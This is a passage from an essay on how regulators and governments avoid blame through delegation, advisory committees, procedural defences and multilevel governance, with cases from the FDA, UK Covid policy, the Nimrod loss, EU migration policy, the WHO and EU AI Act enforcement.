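| A private company managed them under contract | 77.9 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |

Politicians received 4.2 points less blame when a unit of their own local government managed the work than when they managed it themselves. Having a private company manage it made no statistically significant difference. But the results for the unit and the company did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the unit protects politicians better than the company does. Neither arrangement reduced blame below the level among people who did not know who managed the work. Politicians therefore gained more from not managing the work themselves than from telling people who did.

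An American experiment gave a more favourable result for involving companies. *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) surveyed more than 1,500 people, who tended to blame public bodies less when a public-private partnership had failed than when government alone had. A partnership differs from a contract, and attitudes to private companies may differ between the United States and England. James and colleagues suggest that English politicians may attract blame for having chosen a private firm. Hood calls this return of blame to the person who delegated "blame reversion".

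The effect in England was much smaller than in Zurich, where delegating removed more than two-thirds of the penalty. Players in Zurich saw one person make one choice, whereas participants in England judged politicians who still funded the streets and were supposed to supervise them. A minister who sets up a safety regulator is in much the same position as those politicians.

### What newspapers did after reorganisations

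In surveys, researchers describe an organisation to participants in a sentence or two. Newspaper coverage shows what happens when journalists have to work out who is responsible, and reorganisations let researchers make comparisons over time.

Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, analysed more than 1,200 articles about health care in Norway before and after a hospital reform in 2002. The reform transferred public hospitals to the central state, which placed them in separate enterprises with their own boards. Although the state now owned the hospitals, newspapers blamed it less for problems than they had before the reform. The change was substantial but took time to appear. Other events might explain part of it, since the reform happened only once and affected the whole country.

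Denmark's transport minister gained no clear protection when the national railway, DSB, became an independent public corporation in 1999. Among articles in three national newspapers that held someone responsible for good or bad news about the railway, 5.5 per cent put the main responsibility on the minister before the change and 6.6 per cent did so afterwards, up to 2007, a difference that was not statistically significant. DSB already bore the main responsibility in about 64 per cent of these articles before 1999, so the minister may have had most of the available protection without a formal separation.

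After 1999 the minister's share of the blame tended to rise in quarters with more bad news. The correlation was modest, at 0.21, but it suggests that the railway protected the minister least when coverage was most intense. Bach and Wegrich (2019), in *The politics of blame avoidance in complex delegation structures*, found a similar pattern in coverage of a breakdown in Berlin's public transport. The complicated division of responsibility spread blame among several bodies, but journalists gradually focused their criticism on politicians as the crisis continued.

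An independent agency can also use its freedom to blame the minister in return. After a private company won the contract to run some Danish trains, DSB, the state railway, and the minister accused each other in the press. Mortensen (2016), in *Agencification and Blame Shifting*, used the railway's reorganisation to examine whether managers under criticism became readier to blame politicians and whether ministers and members of parliament changed how they assigned blame. Ministers who want an agency that will reliably take the blame might prefer a less independent one, but its decisions would then be easier to trace back to them.

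Sometimes the agency's head takes much of the blame. The chief executive of Britain's Child Support Agency, which collected maintenance payments from absent parents, resigned in 2004 after serious failures. But the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, still had to concede that the failures were unacceptable, and the government passed some of the blame to the computer system's supplier. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) notes that governments can also protect themselves from blame by delegating to international organisations.

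None of this evidence concerns a rare technological disaster. Such a disaster would probably bring the kind of heavy, prolonged coverage under which the Danish and Berlin politicians lost their protection. An agency may still suffer badly in the first weeks, and a head who expects to be dismissed in that time has reason to refuse the task or find a way to protect the agency from blame.

### When the FDA asks its advisers

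Regulators can delegate some decisions. James and colleagues cite David Weimer's research on American regulators who avoided blame for rules by letting the affected groups write them. More often, a regulator asks for advice but keeps the decision. *Why Establish a Federal Advisory Committee?* (Ginsberg and Burgat, 2016), a US Congressional Research Service report, lists avoiding blame on political issues as one reason for having advisory committees, along with public participation and new ideas from experts.

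The FDA's advisory committees discuss some new drugs in public and usually vote before the agency decides. The political scientist Susan Moffitt argued in a 2010 article that the FDA can promote its reputation by consulting them in this way. She later examined the agency's drug approvals from 1986 to 2009 and found that it was substantially more likely to consult a committee about "priority" drugs, which are innovative and may have uncertain effects, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*.

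An agency's choice to consult outside experts on priority drugs does not show whether it cared more about gaining knowledge or avoiding blame. Its staff learn most from outsiders when a drug is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar drugs are also the most likely to cause an embarrassing surprise.

Moffitt also found that, after approval, drugs reviewed by committees whose members had no conflicts of interest were far less likely to need new boxed warnings or trigger safety alerts than those reviewed by committees with conflicted members. This suggests that the quality of the advice mattered, though there were few committees. The FDA may also have had to accept conflicted experts for highly specialised drugs, which could have been riskier to begin with.

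The FDA has since used its committees much less. Of the 482 new drugs and biologics it approved between 2010 and 2021, 114 (24 per cent) had gone to a committee first. *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* quotes Daval, a Harvard researcher, as saying that such reviews were "pretty unusual" by 2021. The decline is hard to explain if officials consult committees simply to protect themselves, because the FDA still faced plenty of criticism.

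Committees can also create blame. *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* reports that in a typical year the FDA approved one drug that a committee had voted against. The best-known example is aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, none of the committee's members accepted the main trial as adequate evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three members resigned in protest. Because of the vote, critics could point out that the agency had overruled its own experts instead of having to argue about the statistics. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) names controversial approvals and a lack of transparency among the reasons the committees are not building public trust as they should.

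### British ministers and "the science"

British ministers relied heavily on scientific advice during the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which had no power to make policy. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired the group. Both often stood beside the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, at televised press conferences in the spring of 2020, where ministers said they were "following the science".

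Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools might prevent, but whether preventing them justified the harm to children's education was a political judgment. By describing the whole policy as science, ministers made the experts appear responsible for both the estimate and the judgment. At first the government also kept SAGE's membership and minutes private, so the public knew that ministers had taken advice but could not check what it was.

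In May 2020 the Work and Pensions Secretary, Thérèse Coffey, told a television interviewer that if the scientific advice had been wrong, she would not be surprised if people thought ministers had made the wrong decision.

When British ministers said they were "following the science" on Covid-19, their advisers replied that they gave advice and ministers decided. The advisers could also point to times when ministers had acted later than advised. In July 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that SAGE, its scientific advisory group, had called in the middle of March for the remaining restrictions as soon as possible. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the lockdown on 23 March. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, later told the Covid-19 inquiry that the phrase had seemed welcome at first but soon became a "millstone"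 for the advisers, and had not helped the government either.

Publishing the minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) made it harder for British ministers to say they were "following the science". On 21 September 2020, SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider introducing immediately. Prime Minister Boris Johnson chose milder regional restrictions on 12 October, and the government released the minutes that evening. Newspapers could then report that ministers had not taken the strongest measure their scientists had put forward. Ministers answered that they also had to consider jobs and education, which had been true throughout the pandemic. England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November.

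The advisers did absorb some blame. Two men accosted Whitty in a London park in 2021. That October, two House of Commons committees called the early lockdown decisions, and the advice behind them, one of the country's most important public health failures. The committees did not excuse ministers, but their criticism of the advice was a partial defence, since ministers had followed it closely in early March and would have looked reckless if they had overruled it without good evidence. In November 2025 the public inquiry judged the government's response "too little, too late". It praised the quality of SAGE's work but found that ministers had made it less useful by failing to set clear objectives.

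The advisers probably protected ministers from blame for a few months, mainly while their advice was secret and broadly matched the policy. Nobody can observe how much blame ministers would have received without them.

### Telling advice from cover

The strongest argument against the view that committees exist to protect officials from blame is that officials often do not know enough to decide alone. CSPI's *Strengthening advisory committees for public health* describes how committees extend an agency's expertise, let the public contribute and make deliberations more transparent. A regulator may have nobody on its staff who has worked with a new technology, and it would then be irresponsible not to consult outsiders, even if doing so also protected it from blame.

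A researcher could test whether officials consult experts for knowledge or for protection from blame by studying cases where uncertainty and controversy, which usually occur together, do not. Officials who want knowledge would consult experts about an obscure product with poorly understood effects and have little reason to do so for a well-understood product in the news, while officials who want protection from blame would do the reverse.

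The way an agency consults its committees can also suggest whether it is seeking protection from blame. A report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government on the FDA identifies several conditions for effective advice, including consistency about which issues go to committees, reliable wording of questions and enough time for free deliberation. An agency seeking cover has reason to pick cases where it expects agreement, word questions to support a decision it has already made, and schedule meetings too late to change anything. Poor management could produce the same faults, so they are stronger evidence of blame avoidance if they appear mainly in politically dangerous cases.

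Officials may also be using experts as protection from blame when they ask scientists to decide what level of risk the public should accept, then present the answer as a technical finding. They gain similar protection when they publicise that they have received advice but withhold its content, as British ministers did in early 2020, and outsiders cannot check the decision. Secrecy can be justified, for example by national security, but few of the reasons for it require officials to cite the secret advice whenever someone criticises the policy.

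An agency that wants no responsibility for a danger may be safer from blame if it never convenes a public expert committee. The experts may conclude that the danger is serious and that the agency should deal with it, and after a disaster journalists will find that conclusion in the minutes.

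## Following procedure as a defence

A regulator can also accept responsibility for a risk but commit only to certain steps. It might require companies to file safety plans, have inspectors complete checklists, hold consultations or give each site a risk score. If a disaster follows, officials can show an inquiry that they did everything required of them.

The earlier model of an agency's choice helps to explain the appeal of this defence. In its first example, claiming the risk left the agency 2 units a year worse off, while declining left it 1 unit worse off. Suppose the agency instead takes the remit and spends the same effort on paperwork, which leaves the chance of disaster at 1 per cent but reduces the blame afterwards from 500 units to 200. Expected blame is then 2 units, the same as the value of the remit, so the agency breaks even and does better than under either alternative. The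 public is no safer, and companies have to pay for the paperwork. If the paperwork proves a poor defence and blame stays above 300 units, the agency would do better to decline.

### Primary and secondary risk

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), the accounting professor Michael Power distinguished managing a danger from managing one's own exposure to it. He began with auditors, whose primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong and whose secondary risk is that they lose money or reputation themselves. Power argued that professions, insurers and governments were all devoting more effort to secondary risk.

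In Power's account, internal control systems encourage staff to follow procedure as a defence because they require staff to leave records that others can check. Staff then worry about being seen to break the rules, which distracts them from the danger the rules were meant to address. University references for students, for example, had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to check applicants. Power also mentioned press predictions that new money-laundering rules would prompt accountants and lawyers to send the authorities many defensive reports. Each report would protect its sender, but the important ones might become harder to find.

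Power thought this behaviour was rational for each person, so no single organization could be expected to stop first. The evidence consists of examples rather than measurements, and Power called his review of twenty years of accountancy magazines impressionistic. He also acknowledged that the two risks can be the same for an organization whose main asset is its reputation. Regulators are partly in that position. If people do not trust a food agency, they may ignore its warning about contaminated meat, so an agency that protects its reputation may also be protecting the public.

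### Risk scores

Many regulators now use scores to decide where to send their inspectors. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes the method. An agency first decides its objectives and how much risk it will tolerate. Officials then estimate how likely each firm is to fail and how much harm would follow, taking account of how well the firm is managed. They turn these judgments into a score or rank, and the agency is supposed to allocate its staff accordingly. By 2010 British regulators had a statutory duty to use such frameworks, so merely having one is poor evidence that an agency wanted to avoid blame.

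A scoring system can still serve as a defence when a firm with a low score causes a disaster, because officials can reply that they sent their inspectors to the firms with the highest scores. *Managing regulatory risks and defining the parameters of blame* (2006), a study of Australia's financial regulator, argues that regulators use such frameworks to try to settle which failures are acceptable. The agency in effect requires society to tolerate those failures, although few people may know it has made that choice.

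Risk scores work badly for rare events because there are too few past cases to estimate their probability reliably. Suppose an agency rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact scores 5, while a common nuisance rated 4 and 2 scores 8, so the agency sends its inspectors to the nuisance. The catastrophe's likelihood may be rated 1 only because nobody has seen it happen. Black and Baldwin point out that a seemingly certain number can hide the assessor's doubts.

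The defence may also fail after a serious failure, when officials most need it. After the banking crisis of 2007–9, Black and Baldwin found that risk-based regulation in Britain was widely seen as having failed to protect the public. Power had noticed the same difficulty in the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life. The occasional failure of an insurer might be statistically tolerable, but many people experienced this one as a catastrophe.

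### Risk colonization

In *A theory of risk colonization* (2006), Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell try to explain how a regulator's concern for its own position spreads through its work. They distinguish societal risks, which threaten the public or the environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the legitimacy of its methods. The process starts when outsiders demand more transparency and accountability, which puts on record failures that would once have gone unnoticed. Every regulator has some failures, because knowledge and money are limited and some companies break the rules.

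In the first stage of colonization, the regulator begins to describe its work in terms of risk. Promising to manage a risk, rather than to ensure safety, admits in advance that some harm will occur, so an injury does not necessarily mean the agency has failed. In the second stage, risks to the public and risks to the agency begin to affect each other. Regulating a danger exposes the agency to new criticism, and its response to that criticism changes which dangers it notices and how it treats them.

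*Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006) describes how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, developed the concept of "societal concerns" to quantify public anxiety about subjects such as children's activity centres, which it considered well managed but a danger to its reputation. Local councils removed hanging flower baskets although there had been no accidents. Rothstein suggests that officials may pay more attention to a problem if they dread a front-page exposé and less if the public is not interested. A severe danger from a new technology could therefore receive very little attention until newspapers discover it.

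The theory seems to fit Britain better than its neighbours. Rothstein's *Exploring national cultures of risk governance* describes how British officials replaced "flood defence" with "flood risk management" and explicitly limited what the government was responsible for. Germany undertook to protect everyone against any flood likely to occur at least once a century, so thinly populated countryside is entitled to the same protection as a city. In the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccinating a third of France's population would have been enough for herd immunity, but the health minister decided to vaccinate everyone because she had no legal grounds for choosing which third. *Risk and the limits of governance* (Rothstein, Borraz and Huber, 2013) attributes such differences to each country's established ideas about what the state owes its citizens and how it accounts for bad outcomes. Officials may not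 be able to defend themselves by saying a risk was tolerable if the public never agreed to accept any risk.

### Six British regimes under pressure

The most detailed evidence on procedural defences comes from Hood and Rothstein, who studied how organizations respond when outsiders demand more openness, meaning clearer procedures, wider participation and a stronger duty to explain decisions. They compared how Britain regulated six risks: radon in homes, dangerous dogs, road accidents, benzene in the air, pesticide residues in food and drinking water, and sex offenders released from prison. Their conclusions about these responses rest on the last three, the only regimes under substantial pressure to be more open.

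Hood and Rothstein considered three ways organizations might respond to demands. They might simply comply, or they might absorb each demand into their existing habits with as little disturbance as possible. Or they might retreat in four stages, an idea adapted from work by the accounting scholar Richard Laughlin. An organization first rebuts the criticism, then rearranges its work without changing its core values. If the pressure continues, new values take hold in part of the organization, and eventually everyone involved accepts them.

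All three possibilities matched some of the evidence. The best fit was a mixture of the second and third, in which organizations mostly stayed in the first two stages and tried to limit their blame and legal liability. Only the regulation of drinking water showed a fairly clear change of values. Hood and Rothstein identified six kinds of response:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Delay | Some EU governments were years late in sending the European Commission data on pesticides in water |
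| Rebuttal | The British government argued that most breaches of the European pesticide limit were harmless |
| Answering criticism in advance | Agencies explained to residents how they managed released offenders, without revealing details of individuals |
| Reorganization | Central government made local councils responsible for assessing air quality |
| Abandoning a service | A few councils refused to house released offenders |
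| Formal written procedures | Food companies kept checklists to show that they had taken proper care |

These responses did not follow a fixed order. Hood and Rothstein therefore replaced the staged retreat model with one they named after the Catherine wheel, a spinning firework. In this model, an organization cycles through responses, trying another if the pressure persists.

All three high-pressure regimes used formal procedures. Police and probation officers had checklists for released offenders, but benzene is a clearer example of procedure as a defence. The government set a target for benzene levels to take effect in 2004, and a council that missed it could defend itself against sanctions by pointing to the action plan it had prepared.

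Three cases cannot establish how common such behaviour is. Where an arrangement made it possible to avoid blame, Hood and Rothstein sometimes inferred that officials wanted to. The offender checklists are stronger evidence, because officials themselves described them as a defence. The study also looked at demands for openness about risks that were already regulated. When nobody is asking about a risk, as with radon, an agency may have little need for a procedural defence.

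### An aircraft that was safe on paper

The loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, shows how an organization can produce a required safety document without removing the danger. The Nimrod had been flying for 30 years and needed a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards of a system and argues that it is safe to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote one with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It ended in March 2005.

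On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, said in a later speech that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, and called it "an accident waiting to happen" (*Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, 2013). The people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

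Someone checking only whether the required steps had taken place could have marked them all complete, because a safety case existed, it listed hazards, and an independent adviser had taken part. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, criticised "audits of process only" and a culture of "paper safety". A careful reader of the safety case should still have objected to so many open hazards, so some of the fault was that people followed the procedure badly.

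An outcome test would have started with the aircraft. An engineer who had not helped write the safety case could have inspected the fuel system to see whether leaking fuel could reach anything hot enough to ignite it. The ministry could then have withheld approval until someone removed the hazard, for example by insulating the pipe. For a rare disaster, an outcome test has to examine a condition that makes the disaster possible, because waiting for crashes would defeat the test's purpose.

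Offshore drilling raises the same problem for a civilian regulator. BP submitted an oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico to the US Department of the Interior as part of the process for starting to drill. The plan listed walruses among the sensitive local wildlife but did not cover the failure of a blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. The investigating commission's staff found that BP's only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which is slow, as Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports.

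A demonstration would have exposed this gap before the accident. The commission later recommended that the department ensure companies drilling in the Arctic had demonstrated that their equipment and finances were adequate for local conditions, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research organization. Officials had accepted less in the Gulf, perhaps for reasons other than fear of blame. The agency in charge also collected the government's revenue from drilling, which the commission saw as a conflict of interest, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

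Demonstrations have limits too. No regulator can stage a real blowout a mile under the sea, and a company may prepare for the test rather than the emergency. A regulator that has watched equipment work and approved it may also take more blame if the equipment later fails than one that only received a plan. An agency worried about blame therefore has some reason to prefer documents to demonstrations, both for oil wells and, under recent laws, for the safety frameworks of AI developers.

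### What procedure contributes

Procedures also have uses that have little to do with blame. Without a common checklist, two officers might assess the same released offender differently, and the offender would find it hard to challenge either assessment. The checklists that Hood and Rothstein studied were officially meant to help agencies direct scarce resources to the right cases. Officials can also learn from procedures adopted to protect them from blame. For example, councils that had to write plans for benzene needed to address local conditions while the government was publishing pollution data.

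Records also help investigators after a failure. Because BAE Systems had kept a list of hazards, the Nimrod inquiry could establish how many the company had left open. If everyone had relied on an engineer's unwritten assurance, it would have been much harder to work out who had neglected what. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" rather than abolish them. The new name would make it harder to begin by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

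Power proposed restoring trust in professional judgment and accepting that a reasonable decision may later prove wrong. The history of British drinking water raises a problem for this proposal. Until the 1980s the law required suppliers to provide "wholesome" water without defining the word, and officials seem to have assumed that the suppliers' professionalism would keep the water clean. In 1980 a European directive limited pesticides to 0.1 parts per billion. British officials at first assumed that suppliers were broadly meeting the limit, but research in the early 1980s found many breaches, especially in England.

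After the government privatized water supply in England and Wales in 1989, companies had to test for pesticides, disclose the results and produce plans for dealing with any breaches of the legal limit. According to Hood and Rothstein, the companies spent about £2 billion on compliance, at their customers' expense, and now generally meet the limit. People may not be much healthier, since the government's scientific advisers had considered most of the breaches harmless. But the procedure did reduce pesticide levels, probably because companies had to measure them and could not comply just by writing a plan.

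## Blame between international organizations and member states

The pesticide limit that made British water companies start testing came from a European directive, but Britain had to enforce it. When one level of government writes a rule and another carries it out, each can blame the other for the result. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has accused national authorities of breaching its limits on particles in the air, and some replied that the limits were too strict. Similarly, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl note that governments blame the United Nations when a peacekeeping mission fails, and UN officials answer that those governments gave the mission too little money or too weak a mandate.

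Before taking on a new risk, an official at either level therefore has to consider who would get the blame if the two levels shared it.

### Why officials blame another level

Most EU laws begin as a Commission proposal, which national ministers in the Council and members of the European Parliament amend and adopt. An EU agency, national authorities or both put the law into practice. To know whom to blame for an outcome they dislike, voters would have to find out who proposed what, who voted for it and who had discretion in carrying it out. *European Blame Games* (2024), by Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues, quotes Hood's description of the EU as "the non plus ultra for blame avoidance architecture". It also cites survey research in which people tended to think EU institutions and national governments were equally in charge, however the work was actually divided.

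Officials who can choose whom to blame usually prefer a target at another level of government. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl give two reasons, loyalty and dependence. National ministers meet often and need one another's votes in the Council, so a minister who attacks a fellow government may lose its support in the next negotiation. Commission officials likewise depend more on their standing in Brussels than on their reputation in any one capital. EU bodies are also convenient targets for ministers because they are less likely to retaliate, since they rely less on voters and find it harder to reach national audiences.

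But accusations must be believable, and blame tends to fall on whoever carries out a policy. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl expect other officials at the implementer's level to have some difficulty shifting blame too. Officials can blame whom they like only if a policy needs no active implementation.

### Three disputes over migration

Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl tested this model on three EU policies that the public widely regarded as failures. The EU agency Frontex implemented the border control policy, which critics held partly responsible for refugee deaths in the Mediterranean. Member states implemented the asylum policy, since the country where an asylum seeker first entered the EU had to handle the claim. The third policy entitled EU citizens living in another member state to welfare benefits there. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl treated it as needing no active implementation, because governments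 only had to refrain from discriminating.

The study collected 1,040 articles from nine newspapers, published between 2010 and 2016, and found 480 statements in which a policymaker blamed another policymaker or institution. For each policy, it calculated the share of blame that went to the EU level rather than to member states. The model predicted only whether each share would be high, medium or low compared with the others.

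| Who assigned the blame | Border control (EU agency implements) | Asylum (states implement) | Welfare (no implementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National governments | Predicted high: 77% | Predicted medium: 20% | Predicted high: 87% |
| EU institutions | Predicted medium: 36% | Predicted low: 7% | Predicted low: 4% |

All six shares fell in the predicted order, which would happen by chance about once in 90 tries. Preference alone cannot explain the results, because national governments aimed 87 per cent of their blame at the EU over welfare but only 20 per cent over asylum. The opportunities created by implementation cannot explain them alone either, because national governments and the EU disagreed almost completely about who was at fault over welfare.

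The asylum dispute shows how strongly implementation can affect blame. Governments directed 182 of their 228 accusations at member states, though they might have been expected to protect one another. Austria and Germany accused Italy of letting refugees travel north, France condemned Hungary's treatment of refugees, and Hungary blamed Germany for encouraging them to come.

Some of the evidence is thin. EU institutions made only 26 accusations over welfare, and national governments' 20 per cent over asylum, classed as "medium", is closer to the "low" results than to the other "medium" one. All the newspapers came from northern and central Europe except one with a pan-European readership. Whether the welfare policy needed no implementation is also debatable, since national offices paid the benefits and one commissioner blamed the British government for paying out too much. Heinkelmann-Wild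 and Zangl call the study a plausibility probe and say the model still needs testing on other policies and on organizations such as the UN.

### Independent agents and outside agents

Governments can also change who gets blamed for a policy by delegating work to an agent. In *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, published online in 2021, Heinkelmann-Wild and three co-authors distinguish two effects of delegation. Blame shifting means people still complain about a policy but direct fewer of their complaints at the government. Blame obfuscation means people complain less altogether. The researchers expected an agent to shift blame if it was independent of governments, because it would visibly be responsible for its own decisions. They expected an agent outside the governments' own institutions, such as a private company or a foreign state, to obfuscate blame, because journalists and opposition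 parties pay less attention to outsiders.

They looked for each effect by comparing newspaper coverage before and after a change of agent. They searched the Guardian and two newspapers each from Germany, France and Austria for the 12 months after each act of delegation. They counted a statement if someone held a clearly named target responsible for the disputed policy. The statement could come from a journalist, an expert or an opposition politician as well as from a government. They found 424 statements in 348 articles.

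The blame-shifting comparison covered rescues of heavily indebted eurozone countries. In May 2010 governments set up rescue funds that they largely controlled. In the summer of 2012 the independent European Central Bank took on a much larger role after its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The number of blame statements fell from 112 to 89, which was not statistically significant. But the share aimed at member states dropped from 62 to 34 per cent, while the share aimed at the bank rose from 8 to 43 per cent. Germany's finance minister was among those who criticized the bank.

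To study blame obfuscation, the researchers compared border control under Frontex with the period after February 2017, when EU governments began to rely on the Libyan coast guard, which they funded, equipped and trained. Statements assigning blame fell by 64 per cent, from 164 to 59. Member states received a similar share of the blame in both periods, at 38 and 31 per cent, but far fewer accusations. Governments did not need to blame the Libyans, because opposition parties at home had largely stopped accusing the governments.

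In both comparisons, the crisis eased over time, which could have reduced blame regardless of who was in charge. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that easing pressure should have affected both cases similarly. Instead, the number of statements fell clearly only for border control, and the governments' share fell clearly only for the bailouts.

This reply is more convincing for the bailouts than for border control. An easing crisis might reduce complaints, but it does not obviously explain why people would complain about the central bank instead of governments. For border control, an easing crisis would produce the same drop in complaints, and arrivals in Europe by sea fell from more than a million in 2015 to fewer than 200,000 in 2017. The article also gives both November 2014 and November 2015 as the start of the Frontex period, which affects how much of the crisis that period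 covers. The evidence that independent agents shift blame is therefore stronger than the evidence that outside agents make it disappear.

These results agree with experiments in which people punished someone less for an unfair choice if that person had let another person make it. They also suggest that a government wanting to avoid blame for a dangerous technology might delegate to an independent regulator, which would take the blame after a disaster, or to a private inspector or foreign authority, which might keep the subject out of the news. Heinkelmann-Wild and co-authors think an agent that is both independent and external would have both effects, but they did not test this. They argue that governments should not delegate in these ways without adding another way to hold themselves to account.

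### Ten European policy failures

*European Blame Games* extends the research to ten failures and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that public debate tends to place blame on those responsible, because journalists, experts and opponents expose implausible accusations. Politicians who expect this avoid accusations that could damage their credibility.

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues first ask how a policy failed. If a few governments blocked a decision or broke an agreed rule, people can identify them fairly easily. If the policy worked badly, they expect blame to fall on whichever level made it, the EU or its member states. When both levels made the policy, as is the case for many EU policies, they expect blame to fall on whoever implemented it. They expect blame to spread across vague targets such as "Brussels" or "Europe" only when both levels also share the implementation.

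The ten cases matched these expectations:

| Main target of blame | Policy failures |
|---|---|
| Particular member states | Inaction over Libya's civil war; missed climate targets under the Paris Agreement; the asylum system; loans to indebted eurozone states |
| Particular EU institutions | Central bank bond-buying; welfare entitlements; border control after 2016 |
| "The EU" or "the member states" in general | Weak sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea; carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol; border control from 2010 to 2015 |

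Border control appears twice because a reform in 2016 gave Frontex many more powers. Before the reform, when Frontex and national border guards shared the work, 67 per cent of blame went to vague targets and only 11 per cent to particular EU institutions. Afterwards, particular EU institutions, chiefly Frontex, received 42 per cent and particular member states 37 per cent. An agency that gains powers may attract blame that previously went to nobody in particular. But Frontex was also accused in those years of helping to push asylum seekers back illegally and covering this up, so its conduct probably explains part of the increase.

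The book's classifications are a weakness. It treats border control before 2016 as shared between Frontex and member states, whereas Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl's earlier article treated much the same period as a case of EU implementation. The book also describes the welfare rules as the work of EU institutions, although the article treated all three migration policies as jointly made. Each classification suits the theory in the publication that uses it. In a fairer test, researchers would classify each policy before looking at who was blamed, and preferably before the policy failed.

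### The World Health Organization and Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a duty to warn the world about Covid-19 but little power to find out what was happening or to make governments act. Its member states had set these limits in the International Health Regulations, which they revised in 2005. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can ask a government to verify a rumour, but it cannot send investigators without permission or punish a government for withholding information. Its recommendations during an emergency are not binding.

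In mid-January 2020 the WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Its emergency committee was divided on 22 and 23 January over whether to declare an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one until 30 January. The WHO also advised against restricting travel. In April the US president, Donald Trump, suspended American funding and accused the organization of mismanaging the outbreak and covering up its spread. Tedros replied that the world should have listened when the WHO raised the alarm, and that it could only advise governments, not compel them.

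An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members found fault with both the WHO and governments in May 2021. It reported that the WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency about a week earlier, and it called February 2020 a lost month because many governments had waited to see what would happen after the declaration. The WHO was responsible for raising the alarm, so it had difficulty passing on the blame for delay. Governments were responsible for testing, border controls and lockdowns, and many were blamed heavily at home for how they handled them.

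The case only partly fits the idea that officials prefer to blame another level. Trump also blamed China, another member state, and rival powers have little of the loyalty that discourages EU ministers from blaming one another. The WHO publicly praised China's openness in January 2020 while its staff complained privately that China was slow to share data. The WHO needed China's cooperation to get information about the outbreak. An international body may therefore be least willing to criticize the government it depends on most. The European model largely leaves out this kind of dependence between levels.

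Governments have since kept most of the limits. The panel recommended letting the WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send experts at short notice. The pandemic agreement that members adopted in May 2025 instead expressly denies the WHO any authority to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. There are good reasons for this, since few voters would want an unelected international body to close their schools. But the limits also let governments blame the WHO again for failing to do things they have not allowed it to do. The United States left the organization in January 2026, citing its handling of Covid-19 among its reasons.

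### Who would be blamed under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility between EU and national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National market surveillance authorities are mostly responsible for "high-risk" uses. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or controls safety in critical infrastructure.

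The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

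National authorities are further behind. Governments had to name them by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. On 17 June a tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the position as clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. The Commission can begin legal proceedings against a state that names no authority. The authorities must also wait for their main task, because the rules for most high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

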